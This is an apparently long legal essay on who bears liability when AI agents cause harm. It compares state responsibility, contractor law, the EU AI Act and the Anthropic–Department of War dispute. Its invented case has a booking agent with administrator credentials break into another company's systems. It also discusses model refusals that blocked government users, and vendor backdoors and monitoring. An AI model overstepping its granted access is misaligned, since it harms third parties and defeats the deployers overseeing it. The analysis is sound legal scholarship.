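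In Pacholska's example, an automated weapon guards a military base near a front line. One night, villagers fleeing an attack run towards the base, carrying machetes for protection, and do not respond to the warning lights and sounds. In one version, the commander asks human sentries to confirm the threat, then authorises the weapon to fire. In the other, a fully autonomous weapon fires without waiting for human approval.

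Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, starts from the premise that the law of state responsibility recognises only human conduct. An operator who formally supervises a system but has no real ability to influence the outcome may have done nothing that the law could attribute to the state. But people also decided to develop, buy and deploy the system, and Boutin attributes the harm to the state through those decisions. In the second version of the example, the relevant conduct could be an officer's decision to field the weapon without checking whether it was reliable.

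One objection to this approach is that it relies on causation. Boutin does argue that attribution depends on a causal link between a person's conduct and the breach of international law. But the International Law Commission, in its commentary, bases attribution on legal criteria and treats a factual chain of causes as insufficient. A soldier's shot is the state's act because he is a soldier on duty, and nobody has to prove which decision at headquarters led to it. If a causal link were necessary, a state could argue that the machine's unpredictable behavior had broken it.

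Boutin would presumably reply that people can always trace harm involving AI back to human choices. That keeps the state responsible, but some of the choices she has in mind are made by developers. A private company's choices are not the state's unless another rule attributes them to it, so the control tests become relevant again.

Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, avoids this difficulty by treating whatever the weapon does as the act of its user. Her rule covers "unintended engagements", in which the system fails and attacks someone the operator never meant to hit. When a state's armed forces use the weapon, she considers attribution to the state "unquestionable". She warns that any other view would make it extremely hard to establish that a state had broken the law in combat.

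Gaeta's approach is the easiest to apply to a deployer, because the break-in would be the travel company's own act. But it fits a missile that hits the wrong building better than it fits the break-in. The missile is still doing roughly what its user launched it to do, while the booking agent abandoned its normal method and broke into a stranger's computers. Crootof's complaint that comparing autonomous systems with weapons understates their independence applies here. Gaeta's rule alone would not make the travel company liable. She treats the act separately from the user's state of mind, and in a negligence claim the reservation company would similarly still have to prove carelessness.

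Pacholska sees no need for a new theory to cover existing weapons, because the state remains responsible through the commander who authorises their use. For systems that could change their own rules of operation beyond a set framework, she suggests it might be fairer to regard them as agents of the state and treat them much like its organs. The state would then presumably be responsible even when a system did something the state had forbidden, as it is when a soldier disobeys orders. On Boutin's premise, however, there is no conduct to attribute without a human being. The proposal also covered no weapon that existed in 2022, when many military experts thought such systems were pure fantasy.

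Pacholska cautions that, under all these theories, the shooting of the villagers may not be a violation even if it is the state's act. Some scholars, with modest support from case law, think that an honest and reasonable mistake does not breach the rule against attacking civilians.

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes AI agents that would refuse to violate a designated treaty. It favours an updated reading of the commission's articles on state responsibility, under which such an agent's actions would count as those of the state that deployed it. The agent would not need legal personhood, which the paper rejects as unnecessary and possibly counterproductive. The difficulty is getting states to accept the new reading. The paper recommends that states clarify the point, either generally or in particular treaties, but argues that the agents could be useful even if states did not.

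All of these routes assign responsibility to the state that uses the system, which corresponds to the deployer. They give much less guidance on suppliers, because the law of state responsibility determines what states owe. Boutin extends that law to a state's failures when it develops or buys AI, and to responsibility that can arise from the conduct of private developers, but the state is still the responsible party. *Treaty-Following AI* sets aside agents that private actors deploy. A court that had to choose between an integrator and a vendor would need another rule.

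Gaeta discusses programmers only as possible war criminals. She thinks they generally cannot commit a war crime through a system's failure, because they usually work in peacetime and without any link to a particular conflict. She cites Marta Bo, who disagrees. Bo argues that programmers' control continues while others use the weapon, and that programmers could be responsible if they could foresee the risk of a crime. Bo's description fits the vendor in the invented case, which had seen such break-ins in its own tests.

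### Anthropic and the Department of War

Whether a supplier keeps control after delivery is a question of fact, and supplier and customer can disagree about it completely. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In the autumn of 2025 the US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not those on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In March 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic challenged one designation in a federal trial court in California and the other in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

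The department's case began with a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes his warning that Anthropic could disable the model or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Anthropic denied this in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the appeals court. The brief also describes a later declaration in which Michael listed ways the company could affect its models before and after delivery.

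| Control fact | What the department said | What Anthropic said |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping or altering a model in use | Anthropic could disable it or change its behaviour during an operation | It has no back door or remote kill switch, and its staff cannot log in |
| Updates | The model could "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data | A deployed model is static, and the government tests any replacement before using it |
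| Training before delivery | The model could contain hidden biases or backdoors | It can influence the model at this stage, but the government can test the result |
| Engineers with security clearance | They are one way to affect a model after delivery | The department decides whether they get access, and oversees them |
| Logs | No specific claim in the memorandum | It cannot see the department's prompts or how it uses the model |

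Both sides had reasons to describe control as they did. A supplier accused of being a security threat benefits from showing that it has no access, and a customer that wants to exclude the supplier benefits from showing that it does. They would probably take the same positions in a lawsuit over harm, since each would want the other to pay.

On 27 August 2026 the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. By then the government had backed away from its claim about backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The court found it undisputed that Anthropic had no such access. The version built for national security customers recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and the monitoring system could not intervene. The usage restrictions were contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing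 them. Michael had also claimed that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operations. He later explained that the department would have had to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its restrictions. Those calls would have given Anthropic a say in what the contract allowed, but no ability to change a model that was already running.

The appeals court raised the same issue before the hearing in May, when it asked both sides whether and how Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them or their updates, in a question quoted by the law firm Jones Walker. The judges had noted in an earlier order that the department relied on Anthropic for regular updates to Claude, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). At the hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was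 "still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The appeals court upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. In D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding a security risk. In summarising why, he relied on three facts:

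- Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that prevent it from doing certain tasks.
- Those restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked on more than one occasion.
- A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a current overseas operation had left the department unsure that the model would perform as needed.

None of these facts requires the vendor to have access to a running model. The California court had described one set of refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The two courts reached opposite results, but their facts are compatible on this point. A vendor may be unable to access a model after delivery and still have determined, through training, much of what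 the model will refuse or attempt.

The rulings have limited value as precedents on liability. The appeals court was reviewing a national security decision under a statute about the risk that someone may manipulate a product. A victim who relied on effective control would have to prove that someone actually directed a particular operation, which is much harder than showing a risk.

The government's own statements could also count against it in a case brought by victims of a mistaken strike. After the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said that "military authority and operational control" belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reported. Having taken that position, the government would find it hard to argue that the vendor had been in control.

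Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in November. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, since the court had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

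A commercial vendor may have more control after delivery than Anthropic had over the military's copies. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. If the booking agent ran on a hosted model with similar safeguards, the reservation company could fairly ask the vendor why the safeguards had not caught the break-in, but not if the vendor had handed over a copy of the model and could no longer monitor it.

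### How to prove control

A contract shows what each company was entitled to do, but the reservation company also needs to know what each could do in practice and what it did. Different records answer different parts of that question:

- The agent's activity log should show the task it received, each step it took, the tools and credentials it used, and the times.
- Version records identify the model and the product release that were running, and show whether either had changed shortly before the break-in.
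- The product's change history should show who removed the permission check, when, and perhaps why.
- Access records show who could read the logs, withdraw the credentials or shut the agent down.
- Alert records show when the travel company received its two warnings and whether anyone opened them.

Version records are more useful alongside a system card, a developer's report on how it tested a model. Business Law Today's *Show Me Your System Cards* uses the example of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. According to its card, the model scored lower than its predecessor at avoiding four kinds of prohibited content when a prompt included an image, though OpenAI called the differences minor and not statistically significant. Someone harmed by a product built on GPT-5.5 might argue that the company deploying it should have noticed the lower scores. In the invented case, the reservation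 company could compare the vendor's published card with the vendor's internal test results to show what the vendor had left out.

The companies that keep these records could lose by producing them. International courts have faced this problem with states. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), Britain sued Albania after two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. Albania's exclusive control of those waters made direct proof hard for Britain to obtain, so the International Court of Justice let Britain rely more freely on inferences and circumstantial evidence. The Court found that Albania must have known about the minelaying, but it did not shift the burden of proof to Albania merely because Albania controlled the waters.

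The Court gave Bosnia less help in its genocide case. Serbia had kept parts of the minutes of its Supreme Defence Council secret, and Bosnia thought the missing passages would help to prove Serbia's role. The Court neither ordered Serbia to produce them nor presumed that they supported Bosnia's claim, and its vice-president criticised this in his dissent. *Corfu Channel* is the better model for AI, because a court that requires strict proof of control but draws no conclusion when a defendant hides the evidence gives defendants a reason to hide it.

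Domestic rules also vary. When a party to an American federal lawsuit loses electronic records it should have kept, the judge may presume they were unfavourable to that party only if it meant to deprive its opponent of them. The EU's new product liability directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, is more helpful to claimants. A claimant with a plausible case can ask a court to order disclosure, and if the defendant fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The reservation company could not use the directive, which compensates only individuals, but a legislature could write a similar rule for claims between businesses.

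Such a presumption should cover only what the missing record could have shown. If the software firm withholds its change history, a court could presume that the firm knew what the permission check was for when it removed the check, but not that it controlled the travel company's credentials. The firm should be able to rebut the presumption with other evidence, and an independent expert could inspect records that contain trade secrets. A company that lost its logs in an ordinary equipment failure deserves more leniency than one that deleted them after hearing of the break-in. But a company that never kept logs for an agent with administrator credentials should not be better off than one that did.

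A court must also check that the company had the record. Anthropic could not hand over military prompts that it had never been able to see. But the vendor would have the results of tests it ran itself, and if it refuses to produce them, the court could presume that they showed how likely the agent was to break into another company's system.

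## Identify the duties that hiring someone else does not remove

The reservation company may never obtain the records that would prove who controlled the booking agent, but it may not need them. Some duties bind a party because of its position, even after it hires someone else to do the work. A claimant who relies on such a duty has to show that the party owed it and that somebody failed to meet it, but does not have to show that the party directed the person or machine that did the harm.

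Lawyers call the strictest duties of this kind non-delegable. The name is slightly misleading, because the party may delegate the work but not the liability. For example, a school can pay a company to teach its pupils to swim, but it may still have to compensate a pupil who nearly drowns because the company's lifeguard was careless.

### Prisoners of war and civilian detainees

Under Article 12 of the Third Geneva Convention, prisoners of war are in the hands of the enemy state, "but not of the individuals or military units who have captured them". The state is responsible for how they are treated, even if individual guards are also liable. Suppose a state pays a company to guard a camp and one of the company's guards beats a prisoner. The prisoner's government would have to prove only that the state held him and that the beating broke the convention. It would not have to prove that the state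 controlled the guard, as Nicaragua had to prove that the United States controlled the contras' operations.

Article 12 also covers a state that hands its prisoners to an ally. The state may do this only if the ally has joined the convention and the state has satisfied itself that the ally is willing and able to apply it. The ally is then responsible for the prisoners while it holds them. But if the ally fails to follow the convention in any important respect, the first state must, once notified, correct the situation or ask for the prisoners back.

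A similar rule would suit model vendors. They would have to check customers before giving them access and step in if they learned that a customer was using the model dangerously. A vendor that hosts its model could step in by cutting off the customer's access. A vendor that has released its model for anyone to download cannot withdraw those copies, so it would have to meet most of its duty before release.

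Article 29 of the Fourth Geneva Convention makes a state responsible for how "its agents" treat civilians in its hands. This looks narrower than Article 12 of the Third Convention, which covers prisoners of war, because a claimant must show that the guard was an agent. But under the ICRC's 1958 commentary, "agents" includes everyone in the state's service, in whatever capacity, which would presumably include a contract guard. Neither convention lets a state outsource command. An officer of the regular armed forces must be in charge of every prisoner-of-war camp, and an officer or a regular civil official must run every place where a state interns civilians.

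These rules exist because people in custody cannot leave or choose who guards them. The reservation company was in nobody's custody, so it could not rely on them even by analogy. The rules are a better model for AI systems used on people who have no real choice, such as a program that decides which prisoners go into isolation.

### Private companies with public powers

Article 5 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility applies in peace as well as war. If a state's law empowers a private body to exercise "elements of the governmental authority", the body's conduct counts as the state's whenever the body is acting in that capacity. According to the commission's commentary, there is no need to show that the state controlled the conduct.

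If a company runs an immigration detention centre and its guards have a legal power to lock people up and search them, the state is responsible when a guard breaks a detainee's arm while forcing him into a cell, even if the state had forbidden the company to use force. Article 5 does not make the state responsible if the centre's catering manager cheats a vegetable supplier, because buying vegetables requires no public power.

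Many cases fall between these two, such as a company nurse who ignores a sick detainee. The commission did not define governmental authority. It thought that, beyond a certain point, what counts as governmental depends on a society's history and traditions. It told courts to look at what the powers are, how the state conferred them, what they are for and how far the company must account to the government for using them. The explanatory comments in ICRC's *The Montreux Document* (2009) treat criminal investigation as plainly governmental but call it only "likely" that running a prison is.

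Whether Article 5 applies can also depend on how a state delegates the power. The Montreux Document describes the rule as covering companies that a law or regulation has formally authorised. A government that relies on a contract alone might therefore avoid Article 5, even though the company has the same power over prisoners.

Domestic courts can close that gap with a non-delegable duty. In *S v Secretary, Department of Immigration* (2005), the Federal Court of Australia heard the case of two mentally ill men held at the Baxter detention centre. The government had hired a company to run the centre, and subcontractors provided much of the health care. The court held that the government still had to ensure that the men received reasonable care, without requiring proof that an official controlled any particular doctor. It found that the government had breached this duty by leaving its contractors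 to decide how much psychiatric care to supply.

Article 5 itself is of little use in a dispute between businesses, because the travel company has no public powers to hand over. It could matter a lot if a government gave an AI company legal authority to decide who receives a benefit or stays in detention.

### The Montreux Document

Seventeen states, including the United States, China, Iraq and Afghanistan, agreed on the Montreux Document in September 2008, after an initiative by Switzerland and the ICRC. Part One of the document, which is not a treaty, restates law that already binds states and contractors, and Part Two recommends 73 "good practices". Both parts are organised by role, which makes the document the closest thing in this field to an allocation of duties along a supply chain.

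| Role | Existing law, as restated in Part One | Good practice recommended in Part Two |
|---|---|---|
| State that hires the company | Keep for its own officials the tasks that the law reserves to them; do what is in its power to make the company obey the law of war; make reparation for violations attributable to it | Vet the company, set conditions in the contract, monitor the work and punish breaches |
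| State where the company works | Do what is in its power to make the company obey the law of war; prosecute serious crimes | License companies, limit their weapons and require a bond that they forfeit for misconduct |
| State where the company is based | The same | Consider licensing the export of military and security services |
| The company | Obey national law, including any humanitarian or human rights rules that it applies to companies | Nothing addressed to it directly, though it may use the practices as guidance |
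| Its staff | Obey the law of war, whatever their legal status | Nothing addressed to them directly |

The duties in the middle column differ in strictness. The ban on outsourcing reserved tasks is absolute, but the duty to make a company obey the law extends only to what is in the state's power. On human rights, the ICRC explains that states must exercise due diligence and do what can reasonably be expected to prevent harm. Due diligence is the standard Britain failed to meet over the *Alabama*. Hiring a company does not by itself make a state responsible for the company's violations, and a contract alone does not make a manager criminally liable for what the staff do.

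Under the good practices, the hiring state should look into a company's past work, owners and subcontractors before signing, and check that neither the company nor its armed staff have a reliably documented record of serious crime. It should also consider whether the company could pay for harm it caused, and should not choose on price alone. The contract should hold subcontractors to equivalent standards and make the main company liable for their conduct, as far as the applicable law allows.

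During the work, the state should have officials on site with authority to oversee the company and its subcontractors, and should be able to veto or remove individual guards. Penalties for misconduct should increase with its severity, from fines and removing an individual to ending the contract immediately and excluding the company from later ones.

A deployer could adopt most of this list with little change. It could ask for a model's test results as a state asks for a company's record, require the integrator to pass on the vendor's warnings, keep a way to shut the agent down, and reserve the right to end the contract if a supplier removes a safeguard without telling the deployer. The other two state roles correspond to regulators in the country where an AI system does harm and in the country where its vendor is based, rather than to any of the three companies.

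Close supervision can create evidence of effective control, as the minister's intervention at Diallassagou did. The duty in Part One partly offsets that drawback, because a state that stays away may avoid attribution but can still be in breach for failing to do what was in its power.

### The industry code and its oversight body

The Montreux Document is addressed mainly to states, so the companies' own commitments are in a separate 2010 International Code of Conduct. ICoCA, an association in Geneva, has overseen the code since 2013. Governments, companies and civil society organisations each hold four of its board's twelve seats.

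Under ICoCA's *The Articles of Association*, the association certifies companies for three years at a time, monitors their work and receives complaints from people who say a company harmed them. If a company breaks the code, the board can demand corrective action by a deadline, then suspend or expel it if it does not comply. The association can help someone injured by a guard find a fair complaints procedure, but it "shall not impose a specific award", so it cannot order compensation.

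ICoCA (2025) listed 177 companies in the twelve months to October 2025, of which 85 were fully certified. It reported nine complaints against security companies in 2025, seven active compliance concerns and no expulsions. These numbers are too small to show whether the companies behaved well, victims did not know where to complain, or the association was reluctant to act.

The association's structure gives some reason for concern. Board decisions normally need at least two votes from each group, so three of the four industry directors can block a decision. Company fees also made up about 39 percent of the association's income in 2024. In *Weapons, Private Military and Security Companies, and International Law*, Mosidze (2025) finds that the code and the Montreux Document lack effective enforcement mechanisms.

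The association has more influence through its members' customers. According to ICoCA, more multinational companies now require certification when they buy security services, so an expelled company could lose contracts. The association can also make site visits. In December 2024 it reviewed the private guards at Barrick's North Mara mine in Tanzania after UN experts raised alleged human rights violations there. It found no credible evidence against the guard company, but its remit did not cover the police who also work around the mine.

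An AI industry code with the same powers would do little for the reservation company, because expelling the software firm from an association would not get the company the $10 million it wants. But if the code required members to tell customers before removing a permission check, a court could treat the firm's silence as evidence of carelessness. ICoCA is considering revising its own code to reflect new technology, and it plans to prioritize monitoring technology companies that provide security services.

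### The UN negotiations

States have discussed a stronger instrument for more than a decade. A UN expert group on mercenaries submitted a draft convention in 2011, and a working group of governments has been negotiating a new text since 2017. The working group's mandate deliberately leaves open whether the text will be binding.

Governments did not settle the text at their most recent session, on 27–30 April 2026. According to DCAF's *How can the international community hold private military and security companies accountable?* (2026), some worried that proposals would conflict with their existing obligations or domestic law, while others worried that the instrument would burden companies operating lawfully. DCAF, a Geneva centre that works on the governance of security forces, wants the text to clarify when courts can hear cases about crimes abroad and to give victims effective remedies.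 A committee of PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, has recommended a binding framework for Europe.

Two criticisms of the draft would also apply to a list of duties for AI companies. Mosidze notes that some provisions cover companies, their staff and their subcontractors, while others leave out the staff for no apparent reason, and he recommends naming all three throughout. He also wants companies to keep records of everything they do with weapons. Privacy International objects, in *PI's recommendations to amend draft instrument on private military and security companies*, that the draft does not adequately reflect how much these companies now rely on surveillance technology. The working group received its mandate before surveillance was a significant part of the companies' services. A list of AI roles can also go out of date before its drafters agree on it.

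### Providers and deployers under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act already divides duties by role, and its duties do bind. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for professional purposes. For high-risk systems, which include those used to select job applicants, the main duties are as follows:

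- **Providers** must manage risks throughout the system's life, design it so that people can oversee it, make it keep logs, write instructions, and monitor it after sale.
- **Deployers** must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and suspend use and tell the provider if they have reason to think the system is dangerous.

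Neither the provider nor the deployer can avoid its own duties by citing the other's. A deployer whose staff ignore a warning has breached its own duty even if the provider's design was also poor.

An integrator is often a provider from the start, because it builds a system on someone else's model and sells the result under its own name. A deployer or reseller can also become a provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or giving an ordinary system a high-risk purpose, such as using a general chatbot to rank job applicants. The original provider need not cooperate with the new one if it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

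These high-risk duties do not apply yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them for both deployers and providers. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

The Act's duties for companies that supply general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. A vendor must give integrators enough information to understand its model's capabilities and limits. If the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the vendor must also test it against attack, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. A vendor that knew its model broke into other systems, and told integrators only part of what it knew, would struggle to show that it had met its duty to inform them.

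Regulators enforce the EU AI Act, mainly through fines, and it gives victims no general right to compensation. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have made it easier for victims to use breaches of the Act in claims for damages. A claimant today would have to persuade a national court that a breach is evidence of negligence.

### The UK statement on non-delegable duties

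English law reaches some of the same results through the courts. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, has written a legal statement on how existing law applies to harm that AI causes unintentionally. It published the final version on 7 July 2026, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The statement does not bind courts, but the High Court adopted the taskforce's earlier statement on whether crypto-assets are property.

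The taskforce's starting point is unhelpful to victims. Vicarious liability, which makes an employer liable for its employees' wrongs, can cover an employee who uses an AI tool carelessly, but not the tool itself.

Non-delegable duties fill part of this gap. Mills & Reeve note that the final statement discusses these duties, which the consultation draft did not mention. *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes the statement's main example, in which a National Health Service trust buys a diagnostic tool from a developer and a defect in the tool harms a patient. The trust cannot avoid liability by blaming the developer, though it can try to recover some of the money from the developer afterwards. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) lists other such duties, including an employer's duty to provide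 a safe system of work and the duty of anyone who commissions dangerous work on a public road.

Duties that remain after hiring someone else are rare. The leading case is *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), in which a ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by a contractor. The UK Supreme Court held that the education authority could be liable for the contractor's negligence. The court described the victim in such cases as typically a child, a patient or someone else who is especially dependent on the defendant, and already in the defendant's care. The defendant must also have given the contractor part of the task it had itself undertaken to perform, and the contractor must have been negligent in performing that part.

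That last condition raises a difficulty for AI, because the duty in *Woodland* is to ensure that whoever does the work takes care, not to guarantee that nothing will go wrong. If the developer of the diagnostic tool had tested it properly and nobody could have found the defect, the patient might have no claim against the trust either. The taskforce's example is therefore easiest to accept where the developer was careless.

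The reservation company does not meet the other conditions. It is a business, it was not in the travel company's care, and the travel company had not undertaken to protect it. Its best argument would be that an agent with administrator credentials is a hazard to everyone else on the network, much as roadworks are to passing strangers, whom the law protects. But in *Woodland* the court called the cases on hazardous work anomalous and suggested that some of their distinctions might need to be re-examined, so English judges are unlikely to extend those cases to software.

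### *Mobley v. Workday*

In an American case, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which makes software for screening job applicants, for discrimination, rather than the employers that gave it the screening work. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used the software. All of them turned him down, in one case less than an hour after he applied in the middle of the night.

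Workday argued that it was a software supplier and did not make hiring decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal trial court in San Francisco, allowed the main claims to continue. Federal employment discrimination laws apply to an employer's agents, and Mobley had alleged that employers delegated to Workday the traditional hiring task of deciding whom to reject and whom to advance. She distinguished this from supplying a spreadsheet or an email program, which an employer might use while making its own decisions. She found that it made no difference whether software or a person did the screening.

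The ruling came before trial and did not establish that Workday had discriminated against anyone. In May 2025 Lin also let Mobley pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants over 40.

In *Woodland* the party that delegated the work kept its duty, while *Mobley* also extended a duty to the party that took the work on and left employers liable for their own hiring. A victim can benefit from both rules because together they can give it more than one company to sue. However, Lin's reasoning depended on statutes that expressly mention agents. No similar statute protects a business from a break-in by somebody else's booking agent, and a travel company that buys software to reserve rooms has not delegated a function that anti-discrimination law regulates. *Mobley* would be a much closer precedent if the vendor's customers used its model to choose tenants or staff.

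### Who keeps which duty in the invented case

None of the three companies owes the reservation company a non-delegable duty in the strict sense of English law, but each has responsibilities that come with its role and that the other two cannot perform for it.

| Company | Responsibility that stays with it | What it did | Legal basis today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel company (deployer) | Limit what the agent can reach, supervise it and respond to warnings | Granted administrator credentials and ignored two alerts | Negligence, if it owed the reservation company a duty of care |
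| Software firm (integrator) | Keep the finished product safe for its expected use and warn customers of changes that make it riskier | Removed a permission check | Negligence, or product liability if the loss is of a kind it covers |
| Model vendor | Test the model and tell customers about the dangers it finds | Disclosed the break-in behaviour only in part | Negligence, with the AI Act's information duty as supporting evidence if it sells in the EU |

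Even after 2027, the AI Act's high-risk duties are unlikely to cover a booking agent. The reservation company would have to rely mostly on negligence and show that each breach contributed to its loss.

Lawmakers could go further and make the deployer's duty non-delegable whenever the deployer gives an agent the power to act on other people's systems. The travel company would then have to pay if the software firm or the vendor had been careless, even if its own staff had responded to both alerts. This is less harsh than making a deployer pay for all the harm an agent causes in carrying out its task, because the victim would still have to prove that somebody in the chain was at fault. A careful deployer would pay for a defect that its supplier should have found, and would then have to recover the money from the supplier, but it would not pay for a defect that nobody could reasonably have found.

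Duties of this kind fit AI supply chains better than control tests do, mainly because they don't depend on reconstructing who directed the break-in. The travel company can know before it switches the agent on that it must limit the credentials and read the alerts. Under the effective control test, it might gain by not supervising, but here it gains nothing, because records of its supervision are evidence that it took care. Each company also has its own duty, so a court does not have to pick one of the three as the controller.

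Role-based duties work badly when one company holds several roles or when companies can choose their own labels. Mosidze cites reports from the Central African Republic that suppliers sold weapons to the state's forces on a promise about who would use them, but Wagner fighters used them instead. An integrator could similarly sell a booking agent under terms that forbid administrator access, while instructing customers in the installation guide to grant it. Courts should therefore assign each duty according to what a company actually did. The AI Act does this in part by treating a deployer as a provider when it alters a system enough, whatever the contract calls the company.

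## Decide when a supplier pays for its own conduct

The travel company's failure to limit the agent's access does not excuse the vendor for telling customers only part of what it knew. A military contractor likewise stays liable for its own wrongs even if a court holds the state responsible for the same act. In the United States, the contractor is often the only party a victim can sue, because the federal government cannot be sued without its consent (sovereign immunity) and has not consented to claims over combat.

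Individual guards can also go to prison. In September 2007, Blackwater guards opened fire in Nisour Square, a busy Baghdad junction, and killed at least 14 unarmed civilians. A federal jury convicted one guard of murder and three of manslaughter in 2014. The guard convicted of murder won a new trial, and another jury convicted him again in 2018. President Trump pardoned all four in December 2020. Prosecutors did not charge the company over the shooting.

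Contractors sued in American courts often argue that they did what the government wanted. Judges have worked out in some detail when that defence succeeds, and AI suppliers may hope to use it too.

### The dikes and the escape hatch

The defence goes back to *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940). A company built dikes in the Missouri River under a federal contract to improve navigation, and the river then washed away almost 100 acres of the Yearsley family's land, as expected. The Supreme Court held that the company owed the family nothing because it had done only what it was lawfully instructed to do. A contractor loses this protection if it exceeds its authority, or if the government had no power to give it that authority.

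Some contractors have called this protection "derivative sovereign immunity", as if the government's own immunity extended to them. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that description in *GEO Group v. Menocal* in February 2026. GEO runs a private immigration detention centre in Colorado. Detainees had to clean the common areas without pay, and those who refused risked up to 72 hours in solitary confinement. Others earned a dollar a day for cooking and laundry. A former detainee sued, and GEO argued that the government had authorised both policies. The trial judge found that the contract had not required GEO to adopt either one.

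GEO wanted to appeal against that finding before trial, but all nine justices agreed that it could not. The majority reasoned that *Yearsley* gives a contractor a way to show that it acted lawfully, whereas an immunity would spare it from answering for its conduct at all. *Menocal* does not change what a contractor must prove under *Yearsley*, but a contractor whose defence fails at an early stage must go through the trial before it can appeal, which makes the defence less useful for delaying a claim.

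Suppliers of equipment have a related defence from *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). A Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash during a training exercise. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch should have opened inward, although the government's contract required it to open outward. The manufacturer could not satisfy both the contract and the safety duty that the father proposed. The Supreme Court held that state tort law gives way to federal interests in such a conflict, which lawyers call pre-emption, if three conditions are met:

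- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to those specifications.
- The supplier warned the government of any dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not.

The government cannot be sued for choosing a particular helicopter design, and the justices did not want lawsuits against manufacturers to penalise the same choice indirectly. They required suppliers to warn the government of dangers because a supplier could otherwise hide one to protect its contract without being held liable.

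The defence would generally not apply to a stock model, or to a defect that the specifications did not address, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). *Boyle* gave the example of an air conditioner. If the government specifies only the cooling capacity, the manufacturer can provide it and still include whatever safety feature state law requires.

### A broader defence for war zones

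Lower courts later gave contractors much wider protection in wartime. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the federal government for many torts but keeps its immunity for the "combatant activities" of the armed forces. This exception does not apply directly to contractors, but in *Saleh v. Titan Corp.* (2009) the federal appeals court in Washington relied on it to dismiss Iraqis' claims of abuse at Abu Ghraib, a prison near Baghdad. The court barred tort claims against any private service contractor "integrated into combatant activities over which the military retains command authority".

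The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, adopted this rule in 2014 in litigation over the open pits where the contractor KBR burned waste at bases in Iraq and Afghanistan. Both courts reasoned that a state interferes with the conduct of war simply by applying its tort law on the battlefield. A contractor could therefore claim protection even if it had disobeyed the army, as long as the army commanded the wider operation. *Boyle* had protected a supplier only when it carried out a government decision.

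Judge Merrick Garland, dissenting in *Saleh*, compared the contractors' work to the air conditioner rather than the helicopter, because the government had not required them to do what state law forbade. Seventeen years later, the Supreme Court adopted much of his reasoning.

### *Hencely v. Fluor*

On Veterans Day 2016, a man wearing a suicide vest walked towards a five-kilometre race at Bagram Airfield, an American base in Afghanistan. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier, tried to question him, and the man blew himself up. The explosion killed five people and wounded 17. Hencely suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries that left him permanently disabled. The Army concluded that he had probably prevented a far greater tragedy.

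The bomber was Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative who worked on the base. The military had screened him, learned of his past involvement with the Taliban and approved him anyway. It was following a policy called "Afghan First", which required contractors to hire as many Afghans as possible to help the economy and stabilise the government. A subcontractor of Fluor, an American company, then hired Nayeb to work in the vehicle yard. Fluor's contract made it responsible for overseeing its subcontractors. The base's rules also required Fluor to escort workers like Nayeb everywhere except at their work sites, and to keep them in constant view.

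The Army's investigation blamed Fluor's "lack of reasonable supervision" more than anything else. Its main findings were these:

- Fluor's supervisors had a poor understanding of who was responsible for watching Nayeb.
- Fluor did not discipline him properly for sleeping on the job and leaving his work area, although it could have dismissed him for either.
- Nayeb was able to borrow tools that he did not need for his job, and he used them to make the bomb inside the base.
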